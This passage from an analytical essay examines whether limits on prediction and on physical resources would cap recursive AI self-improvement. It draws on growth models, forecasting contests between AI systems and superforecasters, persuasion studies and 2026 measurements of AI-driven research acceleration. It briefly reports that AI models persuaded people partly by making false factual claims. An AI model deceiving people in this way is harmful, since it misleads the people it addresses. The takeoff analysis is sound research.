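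| Time | A without a ceiling | A with a ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.8 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 70 |
| 1 | Infinite | 184 |
| 1.01 | Undefined | 984 |

This system has a ceiling but still grows explosively. It takes 90% of the time to grow tenfold, and then grows a hundredfold in the next 11%. A horizontal asymptote therefore doesn't imply that a system approaches it gradually.

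Ord combines a ceiling with a minimum generation time and expects growth to go through several phases. While people do all the research, capability grows exponentially. As AI takes over the work, each generation takes less time and growth becomes faster than exponential. When generations can't get any shorter, growth is exponential again, but at machine speed. Finally, growth slows as capability approaches the ceiling.

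For example, suppose each loop doubles capability. The first loop takes a year, and each later one takes 10% less time than the last until it reaches a minimum of one month. Without the minimum, infinitely many loops would fit into ten years. With it, the system completes 24 loops in 9.2 years, making it about 17 million times as capable as at the start. Its capability then doubles every month. If the ceiling is a billion times the starting level, there is room for only about six more doublings, so this exponential phase ends within roughly half a year.

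Doubling in each loop is an assumption, although Ord finds growth by a fixed proportion per loop plausible. If each loop added only a fixed amount, growth would become linear once the loop reached its minimum length.

### Which ceiling comes first?

The final level depends on which ceiling growth reaches first. The table shows what might lift each ceiling on Ord's list.

| Ceiling | What might lift it |
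|---|---|
| Weaknesses of the AI that started the loop | Starting again with a better AI |
| Missing training data | Collecting new kinds of data |
| The best possible neural network | A different kind of algorithm |
| The best possible silicon chip | A different kind of hardware |
| The energy and matter within reach | Expansion to other stars |
| Limits of intelligence itself, such as chaos and the need for experiments | Nothing |

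Growth could level off at one of these ceilings and resume when the system found a way past it. If a civilisation spread to other stars at a constant speed, the volume of space it reached would grow with the cube of time, so its resources would grow much more slowly than exponentially.

An intelligence explosion that stopped before reaching the limits of intelligence would produce a system that still had many weaknesses. Ord warns that writers sometimes tacitly assume an explosion would stop only at those limits, and then model the result as omniscient or perfectly rational. Explosions that began with different AI systems could also end at different levels.

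Forethought makes rough guesses about how much each loop could raise effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms. Better software might raise it by a factor of about 10¹², better chips by another 10⁶, and making more chips by another 10⁵ using energy available on Earth. Using the Sun's entire output might raise it by a further factor of 10⁹. In one of its scenarios, software improves explosively by a factor of about 1,000 and then slows down. Growth later picks up again through chips and factories, so its overall shape would be a series of S-curves.

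### Frictions on the way

Genewein and colleagues also expect an S-shaped curve, but say that nobody knows where it will bend. They list seven frictions that could slow AI progress after machines reach human level, and a possible counter to each.

| Friction | Possible counter |
|---|---|
| Good training data run short | Simulations, self-play and methods that need less data |
| The demand for money, chips and energy grows too fast | Income from AI and more efficient hardware and software |
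| Neural networks prove insufficient | New methods, which AI may help to find |
| Research gets harder | More and better AI researchers |
| Systems trained on human concepts can't form new ones | Large groups of AI systems, or learning by interacting with the world |
| Nobody can evaluate superhuman systems quickly and reliably | AI that creates tests and assists human judges |
| Governments or the public slow AI down | Economic and military competition |

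These frictions would affect the growth equations in different ways. Harder research corresponds to a larger β, which slows growth but can't stop it. A shortage of chips limits C. If a system can't tell whether its changes are improvements, the gain per loop could fall to zero, and the loop would stop even if much better systems were possible.

Genewein and colleagues respond to the concern that research gets harder over time. They cite an estimate that keeping up the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the 1970s. But they also estimate that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, enough to run 18 times as many AI researchers after roughly 15 months. This is a good reply for the thinking that research requires, but, as they acknowledge, it doesn't cover the experiments those researchers would need.

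### Can limited power rule out singular growth?

Jafari and colleagues turn physical limits into a condition of the same kind as Ord's. They write the speed of improvement as at most

$$\frac{dI}{dt} \;\le\; \Phi(I)\,\varphi(t)$$

The factor φ is the largest gain per second that the facility allows, set by whichever is most limiting: its power, memory bandwidth or data connections. The factor Φ describes how strongly capability, I, speeds up its own growth. The team proves that capability cannot become infinite in a finite time if φ stays finite and the integral of 1/Φ(I) up to infinity is infinite.

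With a fixed power supply, growth is at most exponential if Φ(I) = I. If Φ(I) = I², the theorem sets no limit on growth, and the equation permits capability to reach infinity. The result depends as much on Φ, which nobody has measured, as on the power supply.

The team's measure of capability has a ceiling, even for a system with unlimited power. It measures how far the logarithm of a system's loss on a set of benchmarks has fallen since a reference date, and the team assumes that this loss has an irreducible floor above zero. For the coin that lands heads 70% of the time, a forecaster whose loss starts at 1 bit and falls to the floor of 0.881 bits gains ln(1/0.881), or 0.127 units.

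### An explosion in computing, a small gain in prediction

Ord's theorem shows how a limit on prediction prevents singular growth. If progress means reducing the loss, the total gain can't exceed the first system's excess loss, so the boundlessness condition fails however short the loops become. A minimum generation time also prevents singular growth, even if the gains are very large, because it makes the Zeno condition fail.

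But computing power could still explode while prediction improved only a little. Suppose computing power grows as 1/(1 − t), and excess loss is proportional to computing power raised to the −0.05 power. The exponent is illustrative, but the scaling law for language models has this form.

| Time | Computing power | Excess loss, as a share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 89% |
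| 0.99 | 100 | 79% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 71% |
| 0.999999 | 1,000,000 | 50% |

A millionfold increase in computing power halves the excess loss, and another millionfold increase would halve it again. A plot of computing power would show explosive growth, while a plot of the loss against the number of doublings would flatten towards the entropy.

Taken literally, the equations imply that excess loss would fall to zero at t = 1, with half of the fall in the last millionth of the period. Real computing power would stop growing before then. If it stopped at a million times its original level, prediction would level off with half of the excess loss remaining, because of the limit on hardware rather than the world's unpredictability. Even Forethought's full factor of 10²³ from software, chips and energy on Earth would leave 7% of the excess loss.

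If computing power grows exponentially, the loss levels off over time as well. Halving the excess loss takes 20 doublings of computing power. In 2025 Forethought estimated that effective training compute had recently doubled about every three months, and that the shortest possible doubling time might be about a day. Each halving of the excess loss would take five years at the slower rate and 20 days at the faster one. The curve has the same shape and the same floor in both cases, but getting close to the floor might take a lifetime at the slower rate and a few months at the faster one.

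These numbers are very sensitive to the exponent. With an exponent of −0.3 instead of −0.05, a millionfold increase in computing power would remove more than 98% of the excess loss. A new algorithm could also break the relationship, as the program for the cellular automaton rule 30 would. And a small fall in average loss can produce a large gain in skill, so a flat loss curve doesn't mean the system's abilities have stopped growing.

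### Learning from a world that doesn't speed up

So far computing power has been the only scarce resource, but some knowledge depends on observations that more computing power cannot speed up. For a simple process with k unknown numbers, an ideal forecaster's excess loss after n observations is about 0.72k/n bits. If there are 1,000 unknown numbers and 100 observations arrive each day, the excess loss is about 0.020 bits after one year, 0.010 after two and 0.005 after four.

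Each halving of the excess loss takes as long as all the learning before it. The forecaster already makes the best possible use of the data, so more intelligence or computing power would not speed this up. One divided by the excess loss grows linearly, so there is no explosion on either scale.

For harder problems, learning can be slower still. Jafari and colleagues use a result from learning theory showing that, for some classes of problems, no method can guarantee an excess loss below a constant times n^−r, where n is the number of observations and r is between 0 and 1. If r is ½, halving the excess loss takes four times as many observations. This limit applies to the hardest problems in the class, and a learner that knows more about its problem may do better.

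A system could also collect data faster by building more sensors or laboratories. If the supply of observations grew exponentially, the excess loss could fall exponentially too. But more laboratories don't make a single experiment finish sooner. Suppose each round of research takes ten days of thinking and ten days of experiments. If thinking becomes a thousand times faster, a round still takes just over ten days, so research goes only twice as fast.

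Physical experiments take time, so any self-improvement loop that needs them has a minimum time per generation. Experiments on software also take time, though less. Genewein and colleagues write that intelligence might grow only as fast as empirical science if AI needs to discover new concepts by interacting with the world.

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, modelled the effect of waiting for tests. In the simulation, an agent repeatedly chooses a hypothesis to test. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. A fraction r of the hypotheses would lead to progress. The chance that a test succeeds is therefore

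$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,r$$

If r is 1%, an agent with a β of 0.1 succeeds in 10.9% of its tests, while a perfect chooser succeeds every time and so is about nine times as fast. Luuk shows that the speed-up can never exceed the ratio of the two values of β, which is 10 here.

Each test takes the same time for every agent. The perfect chooser made all the available progress in 9.4 units of time in a digital setting, where a test took 1 unit, and in 902 units in a physical setting, where a test took 100. It ran about nine tests in both settings, so nearly all of the difference came from waiting. Required authorisations had a similar effect, cutting the advantage of an agent with a β of 0.9 over one with a β of 0.1 from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold in the digital setting.

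The maximum speed-up follows from how Luuk defines intelligence, since nobody can choose the best hypothesis more than 100% of the time. The model also leaves out ways of getting more from each test. Suppose one of 1,000 samples is contaminated. Testing them one by one takes about 500 tests on average. But repeatedly testing a mixture of drops from half of the remaining samples always finds the contaminated one within 10 tests. No plan can guarantee success with fewer, because nine yes-or-no results distinguish only 512 cases.

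A still better plan is to number the samples in binary and run all ten tests at once. The first mixture contains every sample whose first digit is 1, the second every sample whose second digit is 1, and so on. The ten results then give the ten digits of the contaminated sample's number. Better design has reduced the wait from about 500 test periods to one, but it can't make that one test any shorter.

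Researchers can run experiments in parallel only if they can plan them all in advance. If each experiment depends on the result of the previous one, 20 one-year experiments take 20 years. A system could therefore improve its software within weeks but still need years to learn about slow processes, such as the growth of forests.

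## How far below the limit are people and present AI systems?

Premise 4 of the argument for a ceiling is that the limit on prediction is close enough to present abilities to shape the takeoff. Heninger and Johnson describe two kinds of task on which little improvement over people is possible. Some tasks, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that people already do them almost perfectly, and others are so hard that no intelligence could do them well. Premise 4 requires that many important tasks be of the second kind and that people already do them nearly as well as possible.

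### The case for little headroom

Heninger and Johnson argue from chaos. When errors grow exponentially, as they do in pinball and the weather, extra intelligence soon stops improving forecasts. They think this probably applies to people too, because single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically. Some important aspects of human behaviour may therefore be unpredictable to any observer. This would make people harder to manipulate, since precise, long-term control over someone requires predicting their responses. Heninger and Johnson acknowledge that nobody knows whether the brain as a whole amplifies atomic uncertainties into different behaviour, and that performance on many tasks could still improve a lot.

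The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein reached a similar view by studying experts. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009) calls a field "high-validity" if it has stable links between cues that people can identify and what happens next. Sotala reports that they considered medicine and firefighting fairly valid, but thought long-term political forecasts and predictions of individual share prices had practically zero validity. They cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which experts forecast distant political events no better than untrained newspaper readers, and concluded that the task was impossible. They argued that the 20th century would have been very different if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. Nobody could have forecast the century without knowing the sexes of those three embryos, which amount to only 3 bits of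 entropy.

In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more testable claim, which applies premise 4 to two specific tasks. They argued that some fields have a large unavoidable error and that people are already near the limit. Their two examples were forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections, and persuading people to act against their own interests. They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at either task, particularly if the people worked in teams with simple automated tools.

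### Replies to the chaos argument

One reply to the chaos argument is that it would apply equally to people. The world was just as chaotic in 1700, yet people have since learned to do many things that were impossible then. To show that a machine could not go much further, one would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth finding, and chaos theory provides no evidence about whether they have.

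Another reply is that a capable system would choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events, as the inventor of the light raincoat did. This is convincing where such plans exist, but weaker for tasks that consist of forecasting, such as trading shares.

A machine could also outperform people without making more accurate forecasts. Millions of copies of a very able researcher, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could achieve far more than any human team, even though the same limit would apply to each of their forecasts.

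Sotala argues that human intelligence is unlikely to be near its theoretical limits, because it is limited by biological constraints unrelated to how useful more intelligence would be. The birth canal limits the size of the brain, brains use a lot of energy, and neurons send signals slowly and unreliably. It would be a coincidence if the benefits of intelligence ran out at exactly the level these constraints allow. This is a good argument about intelligence in general, but it doesn't work for every task. People forecast a fair coin as well as any possible mind, which is no coincidence because anyone can learn to say 50%. If geopolitics were similar, modest intelligence would be enough to get close to the limit on forecasting it.

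Sotala also cites a study that followed exceptionally talented young people, from roughly the top 1% in ability, into their careers. Of the top quarter of this group, 3% got tenure at one of the 50 best American universities, compared with 0.4% of the bottom quarter. So extra ability still brings rewards at the top of the human range. But universities choose the best candidates for a small number of posts, so a slight advantage can decide who gets one. The figures don't measure how much better the successful candidates' predictions or decisions were.

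In an early preprint, Sotala concluded that the limits of prediction hardly bound AI's capabilities in practice. The abstract of Sotala's revised manuscript omits this claim and states only that AI could still substantially improve on human intelligence. The evidence better supports this weaker claim.

### What superforecasters add

The most relevant evidence in Sotala's paper comes from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting contest that Tetlock helped to lead. Volunteers estimated the probability of events such as North Korea launching a new missile before a certain date. The best of them, most of whom had no special knowledge of the subjects, became known as superforecasters.

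The project measured accuracy with the Brier score. A forecaster who gives an event the probability q scores 2(q − 1)² if it happens and 2q² if it doesn't. On this scale 0 is perfect, 2 is the worst possible score, and always saying 50% scores 0.5. (Many researchers leave out the factor of 2, which gives a scale from 0 to 1.)

At the end of the first year, the superforecasters' scores averaged 0.25, compared with 0.37 for the other participants. The project had selected them for their good results that year, so part of the gap was luck. But they stayed ahead in later years, which luck alone would not explain. Sotala also gives a score of 0.07 for the second year, but it comes from a different publication than the first two scores, so it may not be fair to read the difference as an improvement.

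Superforecasters looking 300 days ahead were more accurate than other forecasters looking 100 days ahead. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* cites a 2015 study that gives 60 days instead of 100, but the study used a slightly different measure, which was how reliably forecasters could tell events that would happen from those that would not.

All the participants could read the same public news, so the others' extra error was excess loss, not entropy. Ordinary people were therefore well short of the limit on questions about the following months. This doesn't contradict Kahneman and Klein, who were writing about longer forecasts. According to Sotala, accuracy falls towards chance for events three to five years away.

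Tetlock's experts may also have done badly because they lacked feedback. Sotala cites a 1992 comparison of professions by the psychologist James Shanteau, who found that weather forecasters, accountants and chess masters performed well, while stockbrokers, parole officers and intelligence analysts performed badly. Weather forecasters repeat the same task and soon learn the result, whereas intelligence analysts face a new problem each time and may never find out who was right. A lack of feedback causes excess loss, which better training could remove. So when experts do no better than novices, the cause could be an unpredictable world or a poor way of learning about it.

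### Why a good score doesn't show where the limit is

If the true probability of an event is p, the expected Brier score of a forecaster who says q is

$$2p(1-p) + 2(q-p)^2$$

As with log loss, the first part depends only on the event and the second only on the forecaster's error, but a contest measures only their sum.

Suppose a forecaster gives 85% to one side of every question and is right 85% of the time. The average score is 0.255, about the same as the superforecasters' first-year score. Every question may really have had an 85% chance of going that way, in which case nobody with the same information could do better. Or a better reasoner might have read the same news, identified in advance the 15% of questions the forecaster would get wrong, and scored 0. The forecaster's contest results would be identical in both cases, so even perfect calibration doesn't show that a forecaster has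 reached the limit.

If another forecaster with the same information reliably scored 0.15, the lowest achievable score would have to be 0.15 or less. If nobody did, it could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.255. So if a machine beats people, we learn that people had not reached the lowest achievable score, but not how far the machine is from it. We learn even less if a machine only matches people, because both may have the same weaknesses.

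Disagreement is more informative, because two forecasters who have the same information and say 60% and 80% can't both be right. Whatever the true probability is, their average excess is at least 0.02 on this scale. In the Good Judgment Project, teams that shared information scored better than individuals with similar training, by 0.05 to 0.10 in the first year and 0.02 to 0.08 in the second. So individuals working alone had some room to improve.

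Sotala expects machines to gain more. People can usually follow only about three causes through six steps in their heads, while computer models can include thousands of variables. But extra detail may add little. Sotala mentions that superforecasters became less accurate when their probabilities were rounded to the nearest 5%. Rounding moves a probability by at most 2.5 percentage points, which would worsen a perfect forecaster's expected score by only about 0.001. The loss of accuracy shows that the superforecasters' fine distinctions carried information, but not that even finer ones would add much.

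### Have AI systems caught up with the best forecasters?

ForecastBench, a test from the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters. According to Epoch AI, the test asks only about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so models can't have learned the answers in training. Earlier claims that AI systems had matched human forecasters often relied on questions about past events. *AI forecasting in 2026* cautions against trusting these claims because information about the outcomes can leak into such tests.

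Some of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting websites. Others are generated automatically from data such as economic statistics, share prices and records of armed conflict. In an earlier update, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101 and superforecasters had 0.081, on the scale from 0 to 1. The institute projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

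By July 2026, the best AI systems had probably matched superforecasters. Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between the two. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into parts, searches for current information and combines the forecasts of several models. Its comparison with superforecasters had a p-value of 0.41, so a difference at least this large would occur by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind were between 0.14 and 0.16. These results don't prove that the systems and superforecasters are equally accurate, but the institute considers parity more likely than a clear win for AI.

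Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters in this comparison last took part in 2024, so the institute has to estimate statistically how they would do on today's questions. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute also warns that the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

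The questions taken from markets have another weakness, because forecasters are given the current market price and can copy it. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the results of the 527 forecasters on ForecastBench as of August 2026. Among those with enough resolved market questions to test, 442 did worse than the price they were given, and none beat it after a correction for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Their similar scores on these questions may therefore mostly reflect how well they used the price.

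This could mean that market prices are near the limit. But a strict correction for 527 tests makes a small real advantage hard to detect, and the excess loss of the market price is unknown.

The scale can also mislead. Since March 2026, ForecastBench has mainly used the Brier Index. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* explains that on this index, always guessing 50% scores 50% and perfect foresight scores 100%. A system that scores below 100% may still have no room to improve. For example, whether a share will be worth more next week is close to a coin toss for anyone without private information, so even an ideal forecaster would get a low score on that question.

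### Contests against living forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, provides a better comparison because its professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems at the same time. Each season, it compares a team of these "Pros" with a team of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score against the Pros, where zero means a tie.

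| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Pros significantly ahead? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

For a yes-or-no question, this score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bots' probability for the actual outcome to the Pros'. The average score therefore measures the difference between the two teams' log losses. In summer 2026 the bots' log loss was about 0.004 bits per question higher than the Pros', compared with about 0.29 bits in the second quarter of 2025. The entropy of the events cancels out of this difference, so the score would be the same whether both teams were almost perfect or equally far from perfect.

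The summer result has a p-value of 0.935, which implies a margin of error of about six points either way, so either team could have a real lead of several points. Individual Pros did better than the team result might suggest. Four of the ten beat every individual bot, and Pros took six of the top ten places, down from nine the previous season.

AI did better in another Metaculus contest, the seasonal Metaculus Cup. Hindustan Times reports that on 5 September 2026 an AI won it for the first time, against hundreds of entrants, and that AI systems also came second and fifth. One win is weak evidence of greater skill, since first place among so many entrants depends partly on luck. About two weeks earlier, people were second and third on a leaderboard reproduced in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). But taking three of the top five places would be surprising if AI forecasters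 were still much worse than people. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, had written a year earlier that the best language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions, but he now thinks they are close.

Betting profits do not yet show that AI can beat the market. Hindustan Times reports that one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months, multiplying the money about 55,000 times. Someone who kept making fair bets until they either reached that amount or lost everything would succeed about once in 55,000 attempts. It was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, and a market with enough gamblers will produce a few such winners by luck. The AI company FutureSearch made 6% on $100,000 between June and September, but that record is too short to settle the question.

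A larger gap remains for conditional forecasts, which are estimates of how likely one event is if another happens. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on such questions about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten expect gradual improvement but think AI is still behind the best superforecasters. Conditional forecasts matter for premise 3 because an agent choosing between actions needs to know what would happen after each one. The agent also has to distinguish causes from associations. For example, bad economic news might make an election victory more likely and also lower share prices, even if the victory has no effect on the market.

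On ordinary geopolitical questions, AI has closed a large gap with the best human forecasters, and nobody has found the limit of accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far, because AI has only drawn with a team of Pros, which is not a meaningful win. But AI would also draw with people while it was overtaking them, whether or not the limit was near.

### Persuasion

AI systems have moved further beyond the human level in persuasion. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with debate champions and professional canvassers. The AI systems were more persuasive than the debaters and nearly three times as effective as the canvassers at getting people to donate real money. If the result holds up, skilled people performed far below the best possible level on this task.

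This doesn't clearly refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who limited their prediction to persuading people to act against their own interests. In their 2025 essay, they had already discussed an experiment that asked people to give a £20 bonus to charity, which they considered a weak test because people often donate willingly. A donor may be glad to have helped, but someone who reveals a password to a fraudster is harmed. Researchers can't ethically test the most harmful cases, so the gap in those cases remains unmeasured.

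The result weakens the argument that an unpredictable brain protects people from manipulation. A fundraiser can succeed by knowing which arguments work on average and responding to each objection, without predicting exactly what each person will do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), an earlier study with about 77,000 participants, found that tailoring messages to individuals helped little. Models persuaded people mainly by giving them many factual claims, some of them false. These findings provide little evidence about the precise, long-term control that Heninger and Johnson had in mind, which would require much better predictions about one person.

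### Predicting how a life will turn out

The best-known evidence for a limit on predicting individual lives is the Fragile Families Challenge, described in *Measuring the Predictability of Life Outcomes with a Scientific Mass Collaboration* (Salganik et al., 2020). Researchers had followed more than 4,000 American families since the birth of a child and collected almost 13,000 variables about them by the time the child was nine. In the challenge, 160 teams used these data to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction from the family home and a parent losing a job. The organisers judged the predictions on families whose outcomes the teams hadn't seen.

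The best predictions explained only about 20% of the variation between families in school grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple statistical model with four variables did almost as well as the best machine-learning methods. Since so many methods failed in the same way, the data probably contain little information that current methods can extract.

But the teams could train their models on only about 2,100 families. By the 0.72k/n rule for simple processes, learning the separate effects of just 200 variables from so few families would add about 0.07 bits of loss per prediction, more than the roughly 0.04 bits gained by explaining 5% of the variation. The survey could contain many small patterns that a much larger sample would reveal. The challenge didn't compare the models with human forecasters, so it doesn't show whether people or machines are closer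 to the limit.

Lundberg and colleagues (2024), in *The Origins of Unpredictability in Life Outcome Prediction Tasks*, looked for the causes of these errors by interviewing 40 of the families. They distinguished errors due to imperfect learning from errors that would remain even with unlimited data of the same kind. Some important events happened after the last survey, so no algorithm could have found them in the earlier answers. The survey also left out some things that mattered. They concluded that we should expect many life outcomes to stay unpredictable, even with large data sets and complex algorithms. This is the strongest evidence in any of these fields for a minimum level of error, but that minimum is for forecasters who have only the survey.

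Richer records can make other outcomes more predictable. In *Using Sequences of Life-Events to Predict Human Lives* (2024), Savcisens and colleagues trained a model on the health and employment records of millions of people in Denmark. It predicted which people aged 35 to 65 would die within four years much better than existing methods. But deaths often follow years of recorded illness, whereas an eviction may follow a sudden loss of income that is not yet in any register.

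## Could measurements show that a ceiling is near?

If self-improvement approaches a ceiling, its growth must eventually slow. On a logistic curve, capability A grows at a proportional rate of k(1 − A/K), where K is the ceiling and k is the rate without one. A system at 1% of its ceiling therefore grows only 1% more slowly than it would without a ceiling, and no present measure of AI capability is accurate enough to detect the difference.

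The table follows three systems that start at 1 and would double every year if nothing held them back.

| Year | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 10,000 | No ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 31.0 | 31.9 | 32 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 | 1,024 |
| 15 | 970 | 7,662 | 32,768 |

After five years the three systems differ by only 3%, although one can still grow 32-fold, another 313-fold and the third without limit. By year ten the lower ceiling is obvious, but the system with that ceiling has already reached half of it.

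Faster growth leaves less time to notice an approaching ceiling. On a logistic curve with the tenfold yearly growth that Genewein and colleagues estimate for effective compute, a capability would go from 10% of its ceiling to 50% in just under a year. Growth could also slow later than on a logistic curve, because Ord allows for any slowing effect that starts near zero and dominates only at high levels. If the growth rate were k(1 − (A/K)⁴), for example, a system halfway to its ceiling would still grow 94% as fast as one with no ceiling.

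A slowdown doesn't prove that there is a ceiling either. Suppose the percentage growth rate falls by 9% of its initial value while capability, A, rises tenfold. This happens in a logistic system as it goes from 1% to 10% of its ceiling, after which it can grow only tenfold more. But under the power law dA/dt = kA^0.96, the rate falls by almost the same amount and there is no ceiling.

Ord draws a similar conclusion about explosions. Whether growth is singular depends on the returns at every level of capability up to infinity, so returns over a finite range can neither confirm nor rule it out. For example, if monthly growth were 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and kept rising in this way, capability would be finite on every date, even though the first few months would look like the start of a singularity. It would grow roughly as $e^{0.05t^2}$, with t in months, which is faster than any exponential.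 Ord still treats rising returns as some evidence for an explosion and falling returns as some evidence against one. He also suggests that AI companies should report their generation times, since growth can't be singular unless these shrink towards zero.

### The measurements of 2026

The broadest measure of AI progress is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research institute Epoch AI. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, says it combines 37 benchmarks. Epoch AI scores GPT-4 (March 2023) at 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150, and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) at 167. The index began to rise faster in early 2024. Todd points out that this was just when people were saying that pretraining, the stage in which models learn from large amounts of text, was reaching its limits.

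METR's time horizons have also grown quickly. *Import AI 455* (Clark, 2026) gives horizons of about 6 hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's finding that the next leading model, Claude Mythos Preview, could work for at least 16 hours. METR could not measure how much longer, because its longest tasks are about that length. Plotting every later model at 16 hours would therefore show a plateau caused entirely by the length of the tasks.

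Even within that range, the margin of error is large. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes for Opus 4.5 at a 50% success rate, with an upper limit of more than 20 hours, which METR considered likely to be noise from limited data. Errors this large would hide a slowdown of 10 or 20%. The horizon also depends on the success rate required, and was only 27 minutes at 80%.

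In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research work in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to ratings made by Anthropic's own models. The technology writer Ramez Naam writes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that on Anthropic's chart Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of research tasks but completed none of them autonomously.

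Naam also examines OpenAI's records of its internal research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help 86% of the time. They succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and that length was much the same in July as over the first seven months of the year. METR's comparable figure for Mythos Preview was three hours. Naam admits that the two sets of tasks differ, but he infers that real research is at least ten times harder for AI than the benchmarks suggest.

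The 15-minute figure could look like a plateau even while the models improved, because researchers may give better models harder tasks, such as ones with vaguer instructions, which would hold the success rate down. A fixed set of tasks would avoid this problem, though it would eventually become too easy.

### Is Anthropic's progress accelerating?

In September, Anthropic found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. METR published a higher estimate on 5 November, after studying the company's internal data for 11 weeks. Its main finding, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, is that the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's own version of the ECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

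METR's estimate depends on which models one counts. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* compares it with two earlier estimates from Anthropic's documents, one of at least 1.5 and one of about 1.7. METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had not changed, apart from a single jump with Mythos.

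METR also had considerable doubts about the result. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it thought the true acceleration could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that its latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered this very weak evidence, partly because a faster employee doesn't speed up the whole company by the same factor.

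METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the following 12 months. This finding bears most directly on whether a ceiling is near, but METR had little confidence in it because its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times during the study. Outsiders can't check the finding because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the published report. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who argued that publishing the details could help others go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but thought it "hard to say exactly how much".

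Neither the public nor the internal figures show progress levelling off. They are much weaker evidence about how far progress can go, because a system with a ceiling can also accelerate for most of the way to it.

### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the supply of computing power stayed fixed. In their model it would if

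$$\frac{g_A}{g_R}\times \varepsilon \times 6.5 \;>\; 1$$

Here $g_A$ is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and $g_R$ is the growth rate of research effort, which includes people and compute. The number ε is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the ECI. The factor 6.5 comes from Epoch AI's data, in which multiplying training compute by about 2.7 adds 6.5 points. The model assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

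The team assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, so $g_A/g_R$ is 1. One more ECI point would then have to raise research effort by at least 15%. To estimate the actual increase, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. If all the gain came from those 16 points, each point raised productivity by about 9%, since $1.09^{16}$ is about 4. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain, so the true figure may be lower, but they expect it to rise as AI takes over more of the research.

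By these figures, the loop would need to be about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam, also writing in September 2026, estimates that it would need to be five to ten times as strong.

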